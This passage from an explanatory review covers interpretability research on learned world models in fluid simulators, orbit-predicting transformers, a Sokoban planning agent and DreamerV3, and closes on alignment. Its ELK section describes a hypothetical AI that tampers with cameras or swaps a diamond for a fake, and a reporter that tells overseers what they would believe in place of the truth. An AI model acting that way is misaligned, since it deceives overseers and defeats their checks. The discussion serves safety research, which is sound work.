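They applied rotations of this kind to the main spatial patterns of each pair, with an angle that changed smoothly over time. This reduced the mean squared error by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% using principal components, a standard way of summarising data, and 4.1% using the raw activations. Simpler edits, such as scaling a feature or adding a constant to it, had no effect or made the predictions much worse. The target was a time-shifted copy of the network's own predictions, so the experiment shows that the rotations can control timing but doesn't show that they make the predictions match a real flow better. It also shows how a stable vortex pattern can correspond to two features that each rise and fall, neither of which would look meaningful alone.

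### Why both Walrus results can be right

Fear and colleagues write that their results increase confidence that such models learn genuine physical principles, while Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no clear match between SAE features and familiar physical quantities. The results are compatible because the two studies defined success differently. Steering succeeds if one direction moves the output in the expected way, and that direction may be a mixture of hundreds of SAE features. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for a single feature that follows a single quantity. In the rolling-ball network, for instance, steering along the velocity direction would work even if no single SAE feature followed velocity.

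Fear and colleagues also had labels, since they sorted the flows into two groups before comparing them. Labels gave probes a similar advantage over SAEs on chess and Othello.

Fear and colleagues steered the last of Walrus's 40 blocks, after which only a decoder turns the activations into a picture of the fluid. A direction in that block could make the decoder draw a vortex in a particular place and have little to do with how the network works out where a vortex will go. However, the edited picture becomes part of the next input, so Walrus then predicts what follows from it. Steering the middle layer would reveal more about the computation. Fear and colleagues suspect that it would have similar effects, but they left this for later work.

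Finally, the steered network ran on its own output for many steps and was pushed at each one, so small effects could build up. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald instead gave Walrus correct snapshots and examined one prediction at a time.

The steering results are good evidence that some directions in Walrus control recognisable aspects of a flow. They don't show that Walrus uses vorticity in its calculations, and neither study tested whether the model has learned the equations of motion.

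### Does accurate prediction require the law?

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets very accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law describing the force between a planet and the sun, and that law also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the underlying law.

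The inductive bias probe trains copies of a network on small new tasks and looks at how they generalise. Unlike other probes, it doesn't read activations. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its data would allow several. A simple case is a walker who starts at the first of five positions on a line and moves left or right.

1. The researchers choose a world model to test, which specifies when two inputs lead to the same state. Here "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2.
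2. They make a small data set in which the answer depends only on the state. For instance, they label each position 0 or 1 at random and provide 100 sequences of moves with the label of the final position.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on this data set, meaning that they train it further, and record its answers for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 data sets, each time with new random labels and a fresh copy.
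5. They check whether the copies tend to give the same answer for inputs that share a state and different answers for inputs that don't.

If $\phi(x)$ is the state that input $x$ leads to and $m_D(x)$ is the answer of the copy trained on data set $D$, the two scores are

$$R = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$S = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

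Both scores are needed, because a copy that always output 1 would have a perfect $R$ and an $S$ of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. On the five-position line, a transformer scored 0.48 for $R$ and 0.68 for $S$, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. Its copies were more likely to confuse two different boards if both allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because predicting a legal move requires only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal, so training does little to make the network distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

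### Five laws of gravity

For the orbital experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and predicted the next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all of the variation.

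The state in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

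They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force, whose correct magnitude is

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. It produced a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. For example, one was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five didn't include distance at all. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time.

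The comparison may seem unfair because the oracle received the masses and the network did not. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no network could infer it from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so those values are enough to determine the effect of the masses. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was again wrong: $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

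The experiment shows that the network didn't use anything like Newton's law when it learned to predict forces, even though it predicted positions almost perfectly. It could still have computed something like a force when predicting orbits, without using it in the new task. We shouldn't treat the five formulas as laws that the network had stored, because symbolic regression will find some formula for almost any set of numbers, and it is likely to find a different one for each sample if the predictions are poor.

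### How changes in training produced ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and at the start of training, its representations of neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those of distant ones. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Since gravity depends on distance, a network that represents space this poorly would have difficulty calculating gravitational force.

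They therefore trained new transformers with three changes:

- The networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby points had similar inputs from the start.
- The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors accumulated when the network ran on its own output, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
- They varied how many past positions the network could use, from 100 down to 2.

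The first two changes gave accurate predictions, but what a linear probe could read depended on the third.

| Positions available | Probe $R^2$ for force | Probe $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The ellipse column covers the orbit's length, width and orientation. A network given a long history seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler would, whereas one given only two positions seems to compute a force, as Newton would. The networks given longer histories predicted better, probably because many past positions help average out noise.

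Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which resembles the rolling-ball rule of doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one. For a planet, we add a term for the acceleration $a_t$ that gravity causes during a time step $\Delta t$:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

This formula also weakens the evidence from the probes. It implies that the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions. If the current position, the previous one and the network's prediction can all be read from its activations, a linear probe can combine them into the force, even if the network never calculated it. The probe could also read the force's magnitude, which is better evidence because the magnitude isn't a simple weighted sum. But Liu and colleagues did not change the force information in the activations to see whether the planet's predicted motion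 would change, so they have shown that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

Their task was also easier than the earlier one, because all their planets orbited a star of the same mass at a fixed point and the network never had to infer a mass. The results make it likely that the original network failed partly because of how it received its data, but they don't show that the same changes would be enough for varied solar systems.

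Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the numbered bins and tried other ways to improve a transformer that predicts orbits. In one version, they also trained it to output the planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. Averaged over five training runs, the mean squared error in position fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units. But angular momentum gave a better result than a control quantity that isn't constant in only three of the five runs, so the benefit may not depend on conservation.

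Learning forces from a few labels remained difficult. The score was the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 if they agree and 0 if they are at right angles. A version of the model that used positions relative to the star, and was also trained to predict how its own activations would change, raised the average cosine from 0.337 to 0.544. A cosine of 0.544 is an error of about 57 degrees, and the result comes from a single pretraining run.

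Following a physical law more closely didn't always make a model's forecasts more accurate either. When Christou and colleagues added the same extra training objective to their most accurate model, its angular momentum drift fell from 0.61 to 0.53 on their scale, but its position error more than doubled, from 0.063 to 0.144.

### Errors that only known physics reveals

Several of these faults would have been hard to find without an independent physical standard. For example, Walrus's predictions for the next time step look identical to the true flow, but when Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared the energy in each at every scale, they found that Walrus consistently predicted too little in medium-sized structures and too much in small ones. Text has no equivalent of this energy comparison, so fluent paragraphs could contain a similarly consistent error without anyone knowing what to measure.

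The steered vortices are another example. Subtracting the vortex direction appears to work perfectly in pictures of the tracer alone, but the inverted pressure field shows the problem. If researchers steer a language model to write more cautiously, they can check whether the text sounds cautious, but they have no second set of values that must change with it in a known way.

Knowing the physics can also keep researchers from underestimating a network. If Liu and colleagues had probed their long-history network only for forces, they would have found an $R^2$ of about 0.9 and might have concluded that it had half learned gravity. But they also probed for the ellipse and found that the network represented it nearly perfectly. An ellipse is exactly right for one planet around a fixed star, and the network that represented it made the better predictions. The features in Walrus that don't match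 enstrophy might likewise belong to an accurate description that physicists don't use.

That possibility needs testing too, since an unfamiliar representation may be a bad one. Tests are useful when two descriptions give different predictions. If a second heavy planet pulls the first one off its ellipse, a network that continues ellipses will mispredict its path, while one that calculates forces could in principle add another force. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks will cope better with conditions unlike their training data.

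## How a game agent's internal plan and world model were read

Walrus and the orbit-predicting transformers only make forecasts. A game agent also acts, so researchers can look inside it for a plan and compare the plan with the moves it then makes. They have done this in most detail with DRC(3,3), the Sokoban agent whose internal grids have the same layout as the board.

### Why the Sokoban agent looks like a planner

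The name refers to the network's three layers, each with its own grid, and the three updates, called ticks, that it makes before every move. Together, the grids hold 96 numbers for every square. A channel is the map of one of these numbers across the whole board.

The network is convolutional, meaning it computes each square's new values from the three-by-three patch around it, using the same small table of weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. A rule it learns for one square therefore applies to all of them, and information spreads one square at a time. The network is also recurrent, meaning its grids carry over from one tick to the next and from one move to the next, so they could store a plan while the agent carries it out.

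No part of the reward depends on having a plan. The agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The first hint that the agent plans was that it performs better with extra computation before its first move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which giving the network the opening position ten times before that move raised its solve rate by 4.7%. An agent relying on simple reflexes shouldn't benefit from this delay. Bush and colleagues also report that DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban despite having no explicit model. Behaviour alone can't show whether the agent plans, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network.

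### Probing for a plan, watching it form and changing it

The researchers first guessed what a plan would consist of. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The answers depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so the researchers labelled the squares after it had played.

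Each linear probe read one layer's 32 activations at a single square. With only 160 weights, a probe has little capacity to compute a plan on its own. The probes did far better than others trained on the board itself. Adding activations from the surrounding squares helped only slightly, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. Lines of arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. These were selected examples, so they also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows matched the agent's later moves better with each tick.

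That result could mean only that the agent settles on a plan, good or bad. There is some evidence that the plans also improve. Among snapshots of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training, those with the most readable plans tended to solve the most additional levels when given extra thinking time.

Finally, they edited the agent's internal plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and added its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For the agent's own route, 90–99% of edits succeeded, depending on the layer, against 28–34% for random vectors of similar size. For a box's route, 56%, 73% and 81% succeeded in the three layers, against 32%, 31% and 4% for random vectors. Random edits worked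 surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly from one random probe to another, so the box result in the first layer is the least convincing. The other results are strong evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read.

### Reading the plan from single channels

The probes show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. To find out how, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of a separately trained DRC(3,3). Their network received a coloured picture of the board and trained for 2 billion steps, eight times as many as Bush and colleagues' network.

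The researchers found that many individual channels can be read directly as a plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 path channels: 20 for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight represent the next action, eight mainly show where targets and other objects are, and 21 are unlabeled because the researchers found no clear pattern in them.

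Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the agent stores the later push in a long-term channel, then transfers it to a short-term one once the first box has passed.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what a channel had stored from earlier and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6% relative to the intact network, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To control for the difference in number, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The plan therefore depends mainly on the path channels' memory. The network may still need the other channels despite the small drop, because it can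 work out the next action afresh each time without their memory.

They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action, and measured how often this worked across 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
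| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Box direction found by a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent direction found by a probe | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels score poorly partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap between 53.2% and 20.7% for the agent's movements supports this conclusion, but for boxes the probe did almost as well as the channels.

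### A plan on a small board

The plan is in individual channels, so the kernels that connect those channels show how the plan grows. Here is an invented board surrounded by walls.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | floor | floor | wall |
| 2 | agent | box | floor | floor | wall |
| 3 | floor | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| 4 | floor | floor | target | floor | floor |

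The agent has to push the box right once, walk around it, and push it down twice. A second push to the right would trap the box at d2 for good.

The table below shows five activations over successive updates. The numbers are invented and the real network is messier, but each change corresponds to a mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe.

| Update | Right at b2 | Right at c2 | Right at d2 | Down at c2 | Down at c3 |
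|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board start two pieces of path. One is a push to the right from the box's square, and the other is a push down onto the target.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen both pieces. The box would land on c2, so a forward kernel adds another push to the right there. A backward kernel also adds a push down at c2, because that push would bring a box to c3, where the other piece of path begins.
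3. The forward path reaches d2, where a further push would hit the wall. The wall contributes a negative value. Meanwhile, the two directions at c2 inhibit each other, and "right" is ahead.
4. A backward kernel carries the negative value from d2 to c2, which weakens "right" there. This is how the network prunes a dead end.
5. "Down" is now stronger than "right" at c2 and suppresses it. The surviving activations form one path: right, down, down.

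The kernels for continuing straight have larger weights than those for turning, which is why the path ran towards the wall first.

Several experiments changed one of these mechanisms to see whether the plan would change as expected. On a board with two equally good routes, one route normally suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. On a larger board, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when a path had faded next to a negative square. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

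A further experiment tested why the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. Each step reduces the reward, so the network might have been comparing lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues instead suspected that the shorter route wins because its two ends meet sooner. They started the network with two partly completed routes, one 13 steps long and one 7, each needing two more squares. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares instead of two, the agent took the shorter one. The agent's rule for choosing a route is therefore not quite the one its reward implies, although both rules pick the same route on ordinary boards.

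### A 40-by-40 board, four more networks and what remains unexplained

The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall, and it fails on some much larger ones because the activations fade as a path gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.2 the weights of the kernels that update the grids, the plan reached further, and the network solved a 40-by-40 version of a level that it had failed before the change. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix describing the experiment gives 1.2 and shows that a factor of 1.4 sends the plan into a loop.

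This is impressive because the researchers worked out the repair from the weights, without further training. But they tested it on hand-built levels and without the whole agent. The stage that turns the last grid into a move only accepts boards of the original size, so they replaced it with a small probe that agrees with it on 77.9% of moves. Rescaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well than rescaling all the kernels that update the grids, which fits poorly with an explanation centred on the path channels.

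The same structure appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had kernels that extend paths, and most showed clear competition between directions. The automatic labels are approximate. On the original network, their F1 score against the researchers' own labels for movement channels was about 0.74.

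Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and the gaps are substantial. They can't explain how the agent decides to leave one box half-way and push another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They also left 21 channels unlabelled, more than a fifth of the total, and their description of the labelled ones is incomplete. A simple regression used the board and the agent's future moves to predict the activations of the box-movement channels. Its predictions correlated with the actual activations at only 0.66, although a more flexible model might have done better.

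The network's design may also have made the plan unusually easy to read, because its memory has a place for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in a DRC agent that plays a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### From an implicit world model to an explicit one

Taufeeque and colleagues say the extension kernels contain part of a transition model, which specifies the state that follows an action. The kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values rule out pushes into walls. This world model is implicit because the designers didn't build it in and the same weights also construct the plan. No separate component takes a board and an action and outputs the next board.

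An agent with an explicit world model does have such a component. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested on more than 150 tasks, learns a model of its environment and improves its behaviour by imagining future scenarios. The core of the model has three parts, set out in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024):

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

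$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ summarises the past, including the last action $a_{t-1}$. The model draws the state $z_t$, its description of the present, from a distribution that depends on the memory and the new observation $x_t$. In the last line, the model predicts that description without the observation. By feeding its predictions back in, it can generate a series of imagined steps. DreamerV3 trains an actor, the part that outputs actions, on these imagined futures. Unlike MuZero, it doesn't use tree search over alternative actions.

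Researchers therefore know where to look for DreamerV3's world model, but must still work out what its activations mean and how the agent uses them. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) looked for the parts of the agent that store and act on memories. They extracted circuits that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters, and used these circuits to edit the agent's behaviour with an average success rate of 90%.

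The 0.16% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Sobotka and colleagues also found that switching off all the weights outside these circuits improved undertrained versions of the network. Choosing which weights to keep can thus add skill that a network didn't have, so a small circuit that performs well isn't necessarily the one the full network relied on. The successful edits are better evidence that the circuits matter.

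### Good control with an inaccurate world model

Probes can read a good deal from explicit world models. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang used linear probes to recover object positions and scores from two models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. But reading a model's present state correctly is little evidence of how well the model predicts the next one.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright and balance it. They planned with a perfect simulator, then added noise to its predictions. Performance fell, even though a probe still recovered the current state perfectly. When they instead left the simulator exact and corrupted the encoder that turns observations into internal states, probe scores and reward could stay high while predictions over many steps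 became useless.

Their paper defines a faithful world model by comparing two calculations. One lets the real world take a step and then encodes the result. The other encodes the present and lets the model take the step. In a faithful model, the answers agree for every state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\hat{f}(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

Here $f$ is the world's law, $\hat{f}$ is the learned one, and $r$ converts a state of the world into the model's internal state. Different states of the world must also have different internal states, or a model that encoded everything as zero would pass.

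Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how well a model meets the first condition. The researchers give the model a starting point and the actions from a recorded episode, and it predicts many steps ahead without seeing what happened. They compare its predicted internal states with those it computes from the real observations. The score is an $R^2$, so 100% is perfect.

A companion paper, *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), reports LRC after one second, averaged over three simple tasks, and the reward for each task out of a maximum of 1,000. The tasks are the cart and pole (CartPole), swinging a pendulum upright, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. All the models worked from pictures.

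| Model | LRC | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (better version) | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 earns by far the highest reward on the pendulum but has a very poor LRC score. Like the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law, it succeeds at its task without the accurate model one might expect.

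Part of the trouble is that a single picture doesn't show velocity. On CartPole, giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities raised its LRC over ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because the researchers improved the predictions of a single model. Giving DreamerV3 the true velocities did not improve its predictions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for reward lets an agent learn shortcuts that work only for its task. The parts of the agent that choose actions and estimate future reward may also contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the explicit model. LeWM has no such backup because it learns without reward and chooses actions by rolling its model forwards, so bad predictions lead directly to bad actions.

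The test episodes may exaggerate the problem because they consisted of random actions. world2vec had trained on similar random actions, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own play and might predict better in the situations that skilled play produces. But this can't be the whole explanation, because versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 that received the true physical state instead of pictures scored above 95% over ten steps on random CartPole episodes.

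High consistency doesn't guarantee good control either, as world2vec's CartPole result shows. In a stricter test, the model had to pick the correct future from among 512 wrong ones, and it succeeded only about 39% of the time on CartPole. Its predictions were roughly right but too imprecise to tell similar futures apart, and small errors matter when balancing a pole.

Schmidt and colleagues made world2vec's predictions more consistent by training it, without any reward, to predict how its internal state changes over 10 to 40 steps. In a separate experiment on 71 chaotic systems, they restricted the law it learned to a short sum of simple terms, so that a person could read it as an equation. They show only one such equation, from a system chosen because the method worked well on it, and none of the 71 systems involves actions.

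The two papers share authors and test only simple, deterministic tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as "controlled counterexamples". A few counterexamples are enough to show that researchers can't infer an accurate world model from skilled behaviour. They also make an explicit world model less useful for predicting an agent than it appears, since the agent's actions may not depend on the model's long-range forecasts. In Sokoban, researchers tested whether the agent's moves depended on its plan by editing the plan and watching the moves. The corresponding test for DreamerV3 would be to change its world model's predictions and see whether its actions change to match.

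## What reading an agent's world model would do for alignment

Reading the plan in a Sokoban agent's path channels shows which moves the agent is about to make. In Sokoban that is enough, because anyone can see where the moves lead. But a frontier agent might propose a long series of actions whose results people can't work out. It would then help to know what results the agent predicts, and this is the main reason alignment researchers care about world models.

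### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's recent pictures and a possible series of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some actions could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predicted video would still look perfect. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations to predict such a video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a network to report facts like this.

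In his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the example of a video model that may infer the positions and velocities of objects because they help it predict the next frame. He argues that eliciting such knowledge even in straightforward cases would solve much of the problem of deploying powerful AI safely.

The simplest approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions. People train it on situations they understand and hope it also answers correctly in situations they don't understand.

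An invented example shows how this can fail. A sealed tank has a pressure gauge that reads correctly up to 5 but shows 5 for anything higher, and nobody knows about the fault. A network learns to predict the gauge's readings from past readings and a record of heating and cooling. Each minute of heating raises the pressure by 1, and each minute of cooling lowers it by 1. If the pressure has climbed to 9, the gauge keeps showing 5 through four minutes of cooling before it starts to fall. A network that tracked only the reading would predict an immediate fall. To predict the delay, the network has to track the real pressure or something equivalent.

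Researchers train a reporter on recordings in which the pressure stayed below 5. People label the recordings by looking at the gauge, and every label is correct. Two different reporters fit these labels perfectly.

| Real pressure | Gauge | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (in training) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 (in training) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 (not in training) | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The direct translator converts the network's representation of the pressure into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the gauge. Nothing in the labels favours the direct translator. If the training data included a few recordings of the stuck gauge mislabelled as 5, the human simulator would fit the labels better, because it would reproduce the mistake.

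The consequences are worse if a planner relies on the reporter. Suppose the planner looks for the fastest way to heat the tank while keeping the reported pressure below 6. The human simulator reports a pressure below 6 for every schedule, including those that burst the tank. A second gauge would solve this particular problem, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on extra sensors, because a capable system might find actions that fool those too.

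"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers several ways to make training favour the direct translator, and looks for a counterexample to each. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, translating atoms into "diamond" could be more complicated than imitating a person. Another is to penalise reporters that depend on the predicted video, which the network computes last and which a human simulator seems to need. But if a thief tampers with the camera first and only later decides whether to steal, the network can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.

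Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can find any plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that a reporter could become a human simulator, but not how often this would happen in practice.

### Would a readable world model be enough?

Some alignment researchers have argued for a more ambitious goal than answering particular questions, which is to be able to read and edit everything in an advanced system's world model. They claim this would be enough to align the system, even if its plans and goals remained opaque.

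The argument starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. If people want an AI to keep a diamond in a vault, for example, it is much easier to reward the AI for what a camera shows than for whether the diamond is there. With a readable world model, developers could find the variable that represents the diamond and define the goal in terms of it. They would train a model that only makes predictions, interpret it, and then build an agent that uses it to pursue that goal. Since they would supply the goal themselves, they wouldn't have to discover an existing agent's goals.

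Reading an agent's world model depends on two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that useful concepts such as "tree" reflect real patterns in the world, so different learners should arrive at them independently. The second is that the world model is a separate module with a consistent format. Supporters expect this because an advanced agent has to combine information from different areas. For example, an agent playing chess against someone while arguing with them could use the fact that the argument is distracting its opponent. If all this information had one format, researchers might be able to decode it all at once. They have less reason to expect a common format for an agent's goals and habits.

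The evidence for a separate module is mixed, as supporters admit. Researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers about the tower then fitted the new location, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The Sokoban agent has no separate module, and DreamerV3 has one only because its designers built it in.

Networks also do not always learn the same concepts, even when they are trained on the same planets. The orbit-predicting transformers represented either ellipses or forces, depending on how many past positions they received. Critics of the argument add that a world model may contain several slightly different versions of a concept, and an agent built around the wrong one would pursue something its developers did not intend.

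The small networks that researchers have examined so far give the argument little support. It could still hold for more advanced systems, whose wider range of tasks might force them to keep their knowledge in one place.

### A theorem about general agents

A world model can only help with safety if capable agents have one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions they must. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Here it means an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the true probability $p$ that an action leads from one state to another, for every action and every pair of states.

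The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from any other state. The probabilities must not change over time. The agent must be able to pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines an estimate whose error satisfies

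$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For example, if the true probability is 0.5, $n$ is 201 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.05. If the agent is half as successful as an optimal one, the limit rises to about 0.07. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore encode a good deal of information about its environment, even if it is unreliable.

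The proof recovers this knowledge by making the agent choose between bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.3, and the door closes again after each push. We offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most $k$ times. Or it can press a red button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than $k$ times. It must choose a button before it starts pushing, and a robot that always makes the best choice will behave like this:

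| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The robot switches buttons at $k = 3$, which gives an estimate of 3 openings in 10 pushes, or 0.3. More pushes would give a more precise estimate. An imperfect robot may choose the wrong button, but only when the two chances are close.

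Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only goals they can reach with their next action, because even optimal behaviour on those goals gives no information about the probabilities.

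TD-MPC2 can earn high reward with a poor explicit model without contradicting the theorem. It was scored on one task at a time, whereas the theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. The knowledge could also be anywhere in the agent, including the part that chooses actions.

For the same reason, the theorem offers little help with reading activations. The procedure recovers a world model from the agent's choices of goals, and it must start with a list of the environment's states. The theorem doesn't show that the world model's probabilities are in a form a probe can read. Richens and colleagues also stress that they haven't shown the agent uses its world model to plan.

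The agent's world model may be inaccurate for rare events, which often matter most for safety. If the true probability is 0.001, an optimal agent with $n = 201$ could have an error of about 0.003, three times the true probability, so its behaviour would be consistent with treating the event as impossible.

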